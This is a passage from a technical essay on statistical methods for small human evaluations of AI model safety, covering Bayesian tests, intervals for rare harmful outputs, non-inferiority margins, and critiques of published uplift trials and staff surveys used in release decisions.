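The better argument for the Bayesian method is that a quarter of the significant results became undecided once the difference had to be large enough to matter. Its higher number of verdicts, 222 against 199 for the significance test, is weaker evidence because 43 of the 222 come from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of the same tree. Without that pair, the Bayesian method reached 179 verdicts and the significance test 195.

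This Bayesian test uses a prior that makes its numbers match an ordinary t-test. The paired t-test on the five raters gave p = 0.013, so with the matching prior, the probability that similar raters would on average judge B safer on these prompts is 1 − 0.013/2, or 0.993. Switching to Bayesian methods therefore doesn't by itself extract more from the data, and the gain comes from asking whether the difference is large enough to matter.

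"Equivalent" is also a much harder verdict to earn than "better". Even if the follow-up study had found a gap of exactly zero, the flat prior would have given only a 68% probability that the true gap was within ±0.1. Reaching 95% would take a standard error of about 0.05. A narrow prior can supply the missing certainty, since one with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts 95% of its probability inside the region before anybody has rated anything. Readers should be suspicious of an equivalence verdict from a small study until they have seen the prior. (Non-inferiority testing deals with the related claim that a model is "no worse".)

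### Bayesian versions of the rank test

Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian signed-rank test for comparisons across many data sets. In a human evaluation, raters can take the place of data sets. The test treats the population as the observed differences plus one invented observation, all with unknown weights. It draws many random sets of weights, in which the invented observation has, on average, half the weight of a real one. For each set, it calculates the probability that the average of two randomly chosen differences falls below, inside or above the region of practical equivalence. The final probability of each outcome is the share of sets in which that outcome is the most likely of the three.

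On the 54 data sets, the ordinary signed-rank test comparing naive Bayes with AODE gives a p-value of about one in a million. The Bayesian version, with the region of one percentage point, gives AODE a probability of 0.90, which leaves the comparison undecided under the 0.95 rule. The two classifiers differ by very little on many of the data sets.

The test needs care with five raters because the choice of prior can change the verdict. The raters' differences all favour B, and with no region of practical equivalence and the invented observation at zero, the probability that B is safer is 0.999. The ordinary signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0625 for the same data. The Bayesian probability is so high because it rests on the assumption that raters who weren't recruited resemble the five who took part. If the invented observation is a rater who strongly favours A, the probability drops to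 0.93. Benavoli and colleagues made the same check on their 54 data sets, moving the invented observation from one extreme to the other, and the probability of 0.90 changed by less than 0.01 either way.

Their other proposal is a hierarchical test. It assumes that each data set has its own true difference, drawn from a common distribution whose average is the quantity of interest. Unlike a signed-rank test, it accounts for the noise within each data set, and the common distribution has heavy tails so that one odd data set can't dominate the result. Applied to raters, it would model each rater's true margin for B. But it treats the groups as separate, while raters in a crossed design all judge the same prompts. To make a claim about new prompts, the researcher would have to add prompt effects, as in a mixed-effects model.

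### Intervals for small counts

Many small evaluations count successes or failures instead of averaging scores. The usual confidence interval for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this interval works with few observations. They drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the CLT interval has zero width, as though the result were certain. Bootstrap intervals also performed badly.

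They recommend two replacements for the normal approximation. One is the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula available in standard software. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior on the success rate, which gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) posterior after s successes and f failures. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks. The normal approximation gives an interval from 0.2% to 10%. The Wilson interval runs from 2.0% to 12.6%, and the Bayesian interval is almost identical to it. A risk assessment depends on the upper end, which the normal approximation sets too low here. The choice makes almost no difference for Wen and colleagues' 45 unsafe responses out of 100, because that proportion is near the middle and the sample is larger.

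The same posterior applies to the raters' preferences. All five favoured B, which gives a Beta(6, 1) distribution for the share of similar raters who would prefer B. This share has a 0.98 probability (1 − 0.5⁶) of being above 50% and a 0.74 probability (1 − 0.8⁶) of being above 80%.

The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when the data are clustered or paired. Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, only a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on standard errors adjusted for clustering had the wrong coverage at some sample sizes. The Bayesian method also did best when two models answered the same questions.

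However, this comparison favours the Bayesian intervals because the simulated success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. This match guarantees that exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried success rates from other distributions, such as ones where the model usually does well or usually does badly. Coverage was then generally no worse than with the normal approximation and often better, a weaker result that still supports their advice. They deliberately set no sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe. For one proportion, the Wilson interval is enough and doesn't require a prior.

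### Partial pooling in HiBayES

The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian toolkit for evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to analyse nested data, in which repeated attempts belong to questions, questions to benchmarks, and benchmarks to broader domains such as coding. The paper recommends replacing single scores with probabilities. If a developer's threshold for concern on a dangerous task is 25%, for example, it makes little sense to treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming.

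HiBayES uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. The most useful results concern averages over groups of different sizes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions mostly reflects performance on reasoning, while the HiBayES estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains.

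Luettgau and colleagues say that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but their examples don't test this. The smallest benchmark in the first two examples has 257 questions. The third example, which they describe as a low-data case, has ten attempts per task for each model but covers 165 tasks, for 11,650 observations in total. They also ran no simulations to see how often the method gives wrong answers with small samples.

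Having few observations in each of many groups is a different problem from having few groups. 165 tasks provide enough data to estimate how much tasks vary, and therefore how far to pull each task's estimate towards the average. Five raters or two domains give hardly any information about how much raters or domains vary, so estimates of that variation depend mostly on the prior.

Some of the priors in HiBayES are strong. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. The domains actually differed by 37 percentage points, and there were thousands of questions, which was enough data to outweigh the prior. If there had been only ten questions in each domain, and the model had got five right in one and eight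 in the other, the same prior would have put the two estimates within about one percentage point of each other. The estimates would be stable, but only because the prior had removed nearly all of the difference. Missing such a difference would be dangerous if one domain were help with weapons and the other were ordinary chemistry.

The second claim is that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in one model, but estimating quantities together doesn't protect against false positives. Any protection comes from shrinking the estimates, and Ogle and colleagues found that protection unreliable. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter summary, makes a similar claim, that the framework can compare many models "without requiring statistical adjustments".

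HiBayES does include some implicit correction, though, because it calls two models different only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. For two independent and equally precise estimates, this requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the difference, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.006. This is roughly the threshold a Bonferroni correction would set for nine tests. The overlap rule also works poorly for a crossed study, because separate intervals for A and B include the differences in rater severity that a paired comparison removes.

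Luettgau and colleagues use a worse rule for equivalence, treating two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts at a dangerous task, and another in 600 of 1,000. With uniform priors, the intervals are about 23% to 77% and 57% to 63%, so the models count as equivalent, even though the first model's true rate could be 30% or 75%. A developer who makes fewer attempts can get this result more easily. A posterior for the difference in success rates, with a region of practical equivalence, avoids both problems, and the HiBayES software can produce the samples needed to calculate it.

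### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, is an instructive example of Bayesian analysis in a human evaluation. In the trial, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks using the internet, and about half were randomly assigned to use language models as well. The preregistered primary outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

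The plan assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete all three. With those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test at 0.05. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The actual rates were 6.6% (five people) and 5.2% (four people). The risk ratio, the language-model group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

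The preregistered test was a z-test for two proportions, which relies on the normal approximation. When successes turned out to be rare, Hong and colleagues replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value from all the ways nine successes could have been divided between the groups. They registered this change before unblinding. The change did not affect the conclusion, since Fisher's test gives p = 0.759 and the z-test would have given about 0.64.

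The secondary outcomes were success at four individual tasks. The language-model group did better at three of them, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill. Holm's procedure over the four tasks would raise the 0.059 to about 0.24. Leaving it uncorrected was reasonable for flagging a possible risk. The 0.025 deserves more caution, because attendance was determined after randomisation and the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups.

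#### What pooling adds

The primary outcome had only nine successes, so Hong and colleagues used the rest of the data too. After seeing the results, they fitted four Bayesian models to success and failure on all five tasks, including the preliminary pipetting task. They chose a model with partial pooling across tasks and a random effect for each participant's skill. It gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core tasks, with a 78% probability that language models helped. For a "typical" task of this kind, including tasks outside the study, it gave a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that they helped.

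The pooled analysis uses far more information, including 95 successes from cell culture alone. It suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than not, so the trial's headline result should provide little reassurance. The comparison remains undecided under the 0.95 rule.

However, the pooled ratio describes success at one typical step, while a person who wants to make a virus has to succeed at every step. Cell culture, where many people succeeded, strongly influences the ratio. Generalising to a typical task also means treating the five tasks as a sample, and five tasks give as little information about how tasks vary as five raters give about how raters vary.

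Pooling did not lower the upper limit of the interval, which is 2.62 for both the primary outcome and the pooled estimate. It only raised the lower limit, from 0.24 to 0.74. The two ratios measure different things, so the matching upper limits are a coincidence, but the extra modelling helps little if the aim is to rule out a large uplift.

#### What being post hoc costs

Hong and colleagues label this analysis as post hoc and say that the other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which helps. But the problem remains that they decided to pool, and chose which tasks to pool, after seeing a primary result that had gone the other way. Different results might have led them to a different analysis, and the 85.5% isn't adjusted for that possibility.

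The chosen model also predicted data left out of the fit only slightly better than the next best model, which did not pool across tasks. Their scores were −309.0 and −310.8. Including individual skill clearly improved prediction, since the models without it scored below −360, but pooling across tasks barely did. The priors are described only as "weakly informative", though the code is public. The estimate is best treated as a hypothesis, which the next trial could test by preregistering the same model.

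Another analysis found that the language-model group got further through the steps of each task, and it estimated probabilities of 81% to 96% that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 steps, more of the language-model group than of the other group completed the step. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results aren't separate confirmations.

#### The forecasts as a prior

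A researcher at METR who worked on the trial reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A rough calculation shows how far the primary outcome should move them. The forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a risk ratio of 2.25. For a forecaster whose prior is centred there, with a 95% range from about 0.8 to 6, four successes against five lower the central estimate to about 1.5 and leave an 86% probability that language models help. A sceptic whose prior is equally wide but centred on a ratio of 1 ends at 0.92, with a 41% probability that they help. Both have used the data correctly, but nine successes are too few to settle their disagreement, so lowering the estimates somewhat is about right.

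### How the prior on rater variance can take over

Critics of Bayesian methods most often object that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the prior is at least written down, so others can dispute it. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad, uniform priors, because an informative prior helps only if it is accurate, and researchers usually can't check that. Both replies are fair for the prior on the difference between models, because that prior's effect is easy to see.

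The effect of the prior on how much raters vary is harder to see. Benavoli and colleagues, who had 54 data sets, follow a 2006 recommendation by the statistician Andrew Gelman to use a uniform distribution for this kind of standard deviation, with an upper limit so high that its exact value doesn't matter. The table applies three priors to the five raters' margins for B, and to three raters with the same average and standard deviation. The prior on the average gap is flat, and the intervals are for similar raters on the same prompts.

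| Prior on the standard deviation between margins | Five raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/standard deviation (matches the t-test) | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.09 to 0.69 |
| Uniform | 0.04 to 0.56 | −1.34 to 1.94 |
| Half-normal with scale 0.1 | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.47 |

With five raters, the choice of prior changes the width of the interval but not the general conclusion, whereas with three the conclusion depends on the prior. The uniform prior allows for raters disagreeing by several points, which makes the three-rater interval too wide to be useful. The half-normal prior assumes that raters mostly agree, so the interval is barely wider than with five. Neither prior is neutral, so a researcher who accepts the software's default also accepts its assumption about how much raters disagree.

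One reasonable solution is to base the prior on other studies. A developer that has run ten past evaluations with similar raters knows roughly how much the raters' margins vary. Without such data, non-Bayesian methods for small samples, such as Satterthwaite's correction, are a better main analysis. Uncertainty about the raters remains with these methods, but there is no hidden assumption about it.

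A prior solves the problem of singular fits in mixed-effects models, because a Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of the rater-by-model variance instead of estimating it as zero.

### Stopping early

A p-value depends on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data. Benavoli and colleagues count it as an advantage of Bayesian methods that the posterior does not depend on this plan. The same five ratings give the same posterior whether the researcher planned on five raters or stopped after the fifth because they liked the result.

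Stopping early can still mislead. Suppose A and B are equally harmful, so each rater is equally likely to favour either. A developer recruits raters one at a time and, using the uniform prior, stops as soon as the probability that most raters favour B exceeds 0.95. Four raters who all favour B are enough to reach that threshold. If the developer is willing to recruit up to 20 raters, it will wrongly conclude that most raters favour B in about 17% of such studies, compared with 6% if it always recruits 20 and checks the probability only at the end.

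A Bayesian would reply that the prior does not describe exact ties. If the true shares varied uniformly from comparison to comparison, verdicts reached at 0.95 would be right at least 95% of the time, whatever the stopping rule. This is mathematically correct, but the guarantee depends on the prior being right. Successive versions of a model are often nearly tied, and a uniform prior gives near-ties little weight. A developer that wants to stop early should therefore register its stopping rule and simulate how often the rule would declare a winner between equal models.

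### Bayes factors or estimation

There is another Bayesian approach, which compares two hypotheses directly. One says that the gap is exactly zero, and the other spreads its probability over a range of gaps. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. For the follow-up study, if the second hypothesis has a normal prior centred on zero, the results are:

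| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 |

With the widest prior, the Bayes factor slightly favours no difference, even though the estimate is three standard errors from zero. This is because the prior puts most of its probability on very large gaps that the data rule out. Estimation doesn't have this problem, because the posterior for the gap is nearly the same whether the prior's standard deviation is 1 or 10.

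Bayes factors make sense when the difference between two models could plausibly be exactly zero, as when testing whether a company has secretly changed the model behind a service. For two models known to differ, Benavoli and colleagues are right to prefer estimation, because the developer wants to know how large the difference is, which a Bayes factor doesn't measure.

### Sensitivity checks to require

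A reviewer should ask for the following from any Bayesian analysis of a small human evaluation:

1. The researcher fixed the priors, the region of practical equivalence and the threshold for a verdict before seeing the scores, or labels the analysis as post hoc.
2. The main probability appears under a wide prior and a sceptical one, along with the point where the verdict changes. In the follow-up study, "B is safer by more than 0.1" passes 0.95 only if the prior's standard deviation is above about 0.22.
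3. The analysis uses at least two priors for the variation between raters. If they lead to different verdicts, the study has too few raters for the claim.
4. The paper prints the ordinary confidence interval beside the credible interval. If the credible interval is much narrower, the researcher should explain what information the prior added and where it came from.
5. The researcher has simulated data from the priors alone and checked that they look realistic, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend. The half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 would have failed this check for coding and reasoning.
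6. If the analysis pools groups, the unpooled estimates appear too, so that readers can see whether pooling has shrunk a warning sign.
7. The software's sampling diagnostics are acceptable. Separate runs of the sampler should agree, and there should be few or no warnings of divergence.

Most of these checks take minutes once the model is running. Setting the priors in advance takes longer, because the researcher has to find out how much similar models and raters have differed before.

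## Concluding that a model is safe, or no worse, from few observations

In the invented study, model C's average harm score is 0.16 points higher than model A's, with a p-value of 0.099. A developer that wanted to replace A with C could truthfully report "no significant difference in harm", but this would not show that C is as safe as A. Small studies have little power, so a harmful model passes a significance test more easily when there are few raters or prompts. To support a claim of safety, researchers have to show how much harm the data rule out.

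### A study too small to find a difference

*Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* (Gong, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots' answers to 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. Five reviewers agreed on whether each answer was potentially unsafe, for example because it exaggerated what a vaccine protects against. The intervals below are exact, meaning they come from the binomial distribution and not from a normal approximation.

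| Chatbot | Unsafe answers | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |
| Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek | 2 of 20 each | 1% to 32% |
| Doubao | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |

Cochran's Q test on all five chatbots gave p = 0.797, but the data are compatible with large differences. If we treat Doubao's and ChatGPT's answers as separate samples, the 95% interval for Doubao's unsafe rate minus ChatGPT's runs from about −11 to +31 percentage points.

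The comparison rests on far fewer than 20 questions, because a question that every chatbot answered safely cannot show a difference between the chatbots. Cochran's Q depends on how many chatbots failed on each question, and the reported value of 1.667 is possible only if all ten unsafe answers came from four or five questions.

Suppose the true unsafe rates are 5% for ChatGPT and 15% for Doubao, and the two fail independently. A McNemar test, which compares two models using only the questions on which exactly one of them fails, needs at least six such questions to reach p < 0.05. With 20 questions in total, it would detect this threefold difference in about 3% of studies. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 questions.

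Gong and colleagues say their study was not powered to establish equivalence and does not show that the chatbots perform comparably, though a reader who saw only the p-value could easily conclude that they do.

### When nothing harmful turns up

Many safety tests end with no harmful outputs at all. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

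upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a quick estimate with n above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Observations, none harmful | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So a model that gives no harmful output in 60 tries could still give harmful output about 5% of the time. These bounds are one-sided because a lower limit isn't useful when the count is zero. A two-sided 95% interval would put the upper limit for 60 tries at 6.0%.

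Even a low rate of harmful outputs may not be reassuring if attackers can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives a slightly smaller bound, 53% instead of 63% for three observations. The difference comes from the prior, which already gives only a 5% probability to rates above 95%.

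#### The condition behind the bounds

The formula assumes that the observations are independent random draws from the population the claim is about. Sixty prompts made from six requests, each worded ten ways, may be closer to six observations than to 60, and the bound for six is 39%. Prompts that a developer wrote while training the model also aren't a random draw from what attackers will ask. Hand-picking prompts can still be useful, since a tester who looks for the hardest cases may find more harm than a random sample would, but the formula's bound then doesn't apply to any particular population.

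The upper bound also assumes that raters recognise every harmful answer. If they miss a fifth of them and flag none in 60 tries, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

People are harder to sample than prompts. Developers usually choose experts they already know, or colleagues who have time. These people tend to have similar training, have read the same reports and have discussed the model with each other. Sixteen of them may provide much less information than 16 strangers, and if they work for the developer, they may all be biased in the same direction.

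The bound also applies only to the quantity that was sampled. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 17% of all employees think so. The probability that the model could do the job may still be above 17%, because all the employees could be wrong.

### Testing for "no worse"

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the old one by at least a stated margin, which is the largest worsening the developer will still accept as "no worse". The researcher fixes this margin, calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound for the worsening, and rejects the null hypothesis if the bound is below the margin. Only then can the developer say the new model is "no worse".

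The five raters' scores for C minus their scores for A were 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The average difference is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.075. With five raters, the one-sided multiplier is 2.13, so the upper bound is 0.16 + 2.13 × 0.075, or 0.32. If the margin is 0.25, the developer cannot conclude that C is no worse than A.

Even the bound of 0.32 applies only to these 40 prompts. If the gap between C and A varies from prompt to prompt as much as the gap between A and B did, the bound for similar prompts in general would be about 0.44.

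With the same data, a one-sided test for extra harm would halve the p-value from 0.099 to just under 0.05. A developer that had planned this test would have had to report that C is significantly more harmful than A.

The next table applies a margin of 0.25 to three cases. The upper end of a 90% interval is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Comparison | Average worsening | 90% interval | Verdict |
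|---|---|---|---|
| C against A, five raters | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 | Not shown to be no worse |
| C against A, an imagined larger study | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.21 | No worse than the margin allows, but measurably more harmful |
| B against A, five raters | −0.30 | −0.45 to −0.15 | No worse, and safer |

The middle row shows why a claim of "no worse" needs to state the margin used. The larger study would be strong evidence that C is more harmful, but by less than the developer had agreed to tolerate.

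An equivalence test requires the difference to be small in both directions. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. This test is suitable for checking whether an AI judge gives the same scores as human raters, because an error in either direction matters. For a release decision, a non-inferiority test is usually enough, because it is fine for the new model to be safer.

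These tests need more data than people expect. If two models are equally harmful and a study has a standard error of 0.10, as the follow-up study did, it has about a 75% chance of showing that one is no worse than the other with a margin of 0.25, but only about a 23% chance with a margin of 0.1.

Careless rating makes it harder for the developer to show an improvement in an ordinary comparison, but it can help the developer in a non-inferiority study. If raters score half the answers at random, a true worsening of 0.30 would look like 0.15. Researchers can guard against this by mixing in some answers that are known to be harmful. If the raters don't score those answers clearly higher, their finding of "no difference" between the models is weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

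### Who sets the margin

C would have passed with a margin of 0.35, so the choice of margin matters at least as much as the data. A developer that wants to release C has a reason to choose a wide margin.

Drug researchers often set the margin as a fraction of the amount by which an established drug is known to beat a placebo, so a new drug may lose only that fraction of the benefit. A developer can set the margin for a new model in the same way. Suppose safety training lowered A's average harm score from 3.4 to 2.4. A margin of 0.25 lets the new model lose up to a quarter of that benefit.

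The comparison model also needs to stay fixed. If each release is 0.2 worse than the one before, every release could pass with a margin of 0.25, but after five releases the whole benefit of safety training would be gone. Comparing each new model with A as well as with its predecessor would reveal the decline.

A margin on the average does not protect against rare severe failures. Suppose C gave the worst possible answers to two of the 40 prompts, and A had given harmless answers to those two. C's average would rise by 2 × 4/40, or 0.2, which is within the margin. The plan needs a separate limit on answers scoring 4 or 5.

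Ideally, someone who does not gain from the release would set these limits before anyone sees the scores. In practice, AI developers mostly set their own and sometimes revise them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a trial in which experts with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol, and it counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic would have treated an average below 4.5 in the group with the model as an important sign of rising capability. It lowered this threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts, which made the threshold harder to meet. The group averaged 6.6 failures, so the change made no difference this time, but readers can know that only because Anthropic published both thresholds.

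### Small uplift trials

In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used groups of eight to ten people and set limits in advance on the ratio of the average score with the model to the average score without it. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The group with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on a grading rubric and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, a ratio of 2.53.

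That is below 2.8, but the margin is too small to rule out a true ratio of 2.8 or more. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group's average had been 2.5 points lower, and in a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have lowered the average that much. The trial's description does not define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations among nine participants, the one-sided 95% upper bound for the ratio is about 3.4. If they are standard errors, it is above 6.

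Anthropic handled this result well, judging 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out the dangerous level of capability and releasing Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. This decision followed the logic of a non-inferiority test, although Anthropic did not calculate a bound. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without those safeguards, partly because its ratio was 1.70. The upper bound for that ratio is about 2.3 if the ± figures are standard deviations and about 4.4 if they are standard errors, so readers need to know which they are.

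For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a different kind of rule in a trial with 20 biologists. It decided beforehand that the results would be concerning only if the group with the model and the group without it differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. Requiring significance is a poor safeguard because a smaller trial is less likely to produce a significant difference, so a developer could pass more easily by recruiting fewer people. Limiting the upper bound on the difference would instead make a smaller trial harder to pass.

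The same trial found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using the previous model. With ten people per group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a considerable improvement. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy between trained biologists who used web search and ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the same caution applies. Even much larger trials can fail to rule out considerable uplift. In the Active Site trial, the upper limit for the risk ratio was 2.62.

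#### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. They attempted a harmless three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a protein, and those who failed could try again.

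| Measure of success | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On the first attempt, the exact 95% intervals for the success rates are 0.5% to 72% and 15% to 95%, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.52. With five people per group, the test can give p < 0.05 only if the groups differ by at least four successes. People with ChatGPT were three times as likely to succeed by one measure but only a third more likely by another. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike.

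Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should abandon formal hypothesis tests because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record in detail where participants go wrong and how they use the model instead. What they saw while designing their own study supports this. A version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. A pass rate would not have revealed this error, which points to a specific reason why novices fail.

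The argument is convincing for studies of how uplift happens, but less so for release decisions. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that nobody currently needs such studies to give a single go or no-go answer, yet Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 contributed to a decision of that kind. A developer that uses a trial to help decide on a release has to say how much uplift the trial could have missed.

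They also suggest a rule of thumb for sample size. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with the model should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Raising that to 95% would take 299 people, close to the 300 given by the rule of three.

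### A survey of 16 employees

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 staff whether better tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months.

At first, 11 of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with those views, so Anthropic contacted all five. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, however, one of the five never directly answered the question.

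| How to count the answers | Share saying yes | Range for all such staff |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 11% to 59% (two-sided) |
| After follow-up, non-answer counted as yes | 1 of 16 | up to 26% |
| After follow-up, non-answer left out | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |

Anthropic asked the people who had said yes whether they had misunderstood the question, but did not report asking the same of those who had said no, so the follow-up could only lower the count. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, and treats this as a minor issue, but following up with everyone would have avoided it.

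METR also calls the small sample a minor issue. It considers the wording of the answer options a more serious one, because the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have chosen the same option as someone who thought there was none. Surveying 1,000 employees would not have fixed this, since they could all have chosen the lowest option while believing the risk was substantial.

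METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its earlier trials of software developers' productivity. The survey's title and introduction told respondents that it would help rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence from outside the survey, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

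Anthropic described the result as a grey zone. It prepared the risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and this precaution is easier to defend than the survey.

### Three chemists and five teams

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could substitute for a world-leading specialist in chemical or biological weapons. No expert gave it the top score of 4 for uplift. Only three of the experts were chemists, so the formula for zero events gives an upper bound of 63% for the share of similar chemists who would give it a 4. Two of the three gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0.

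The ratings are so widely split that the average of 2 doesn't represent any chemist's opinion. The split is also hard to explain, because each chemist rated a scenario they had developed with the model themselves. The 0 could reflect a severe rater, a harder scenario or an unproductive session. Each chemist could also read and score the other two transcripts, which would take little extra work. The resulting nine ratings would form a crossed design and show whether the chemists disagree about the same material.

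Anthropic also ran an exercise with five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in the subject of the task and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and Anthropic concluded that the model largely closes the gap in expertise. With two teams against three, even perfect separation would give a two-sided p-value of 0.2, so the exercise could not have shown a significant difference. However, treating the groups as alike makes the model look more dangerous, so relying on this weak evidence would make the developer more cautious.

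An outside review in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but criticised the decision for depending too heavily on a few people's subjective judgements and called for outsiders to verify the evidence. These positions are compatible because a conclusion can be likely given everything known about a model even if the human tests alone could not establish it.

#### Current practice

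Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released in November 2026, describes exercises with more participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its results for two exercises with 16 people each. Thirteen participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

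The exact interval for 13 of 16 is 54% to 96%, so most similar participants would probably agree. However, the participants were reporting what they believe would have happened without the model, whereas a control group would have measured it. METR's doubts about such judgements apply here too.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross the biological threshold, but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed it. Without a limit set in advance, a developer can describe any result as a modest increase that is not yet high enough, however many participants the study has.

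Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the model stays below the AI research threshold, and cites a METR estimate that AI has sped up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. One of Anthropic's reasons for ruling out this risk for Mythos 5.1 was that it had not observed a sustained doubling. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 does not rule out a true figure of 2 or more.

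### The developers' case

Developers can reply that these calculations reduce each expert's judgment to a yes or no. An expert spends hours with a model and explains what it got wrong, which is much more informative. Developers also combine the experts' views with automated tests, uplift trials and outside assessments, so the decision doesn't depend on any single small sample.

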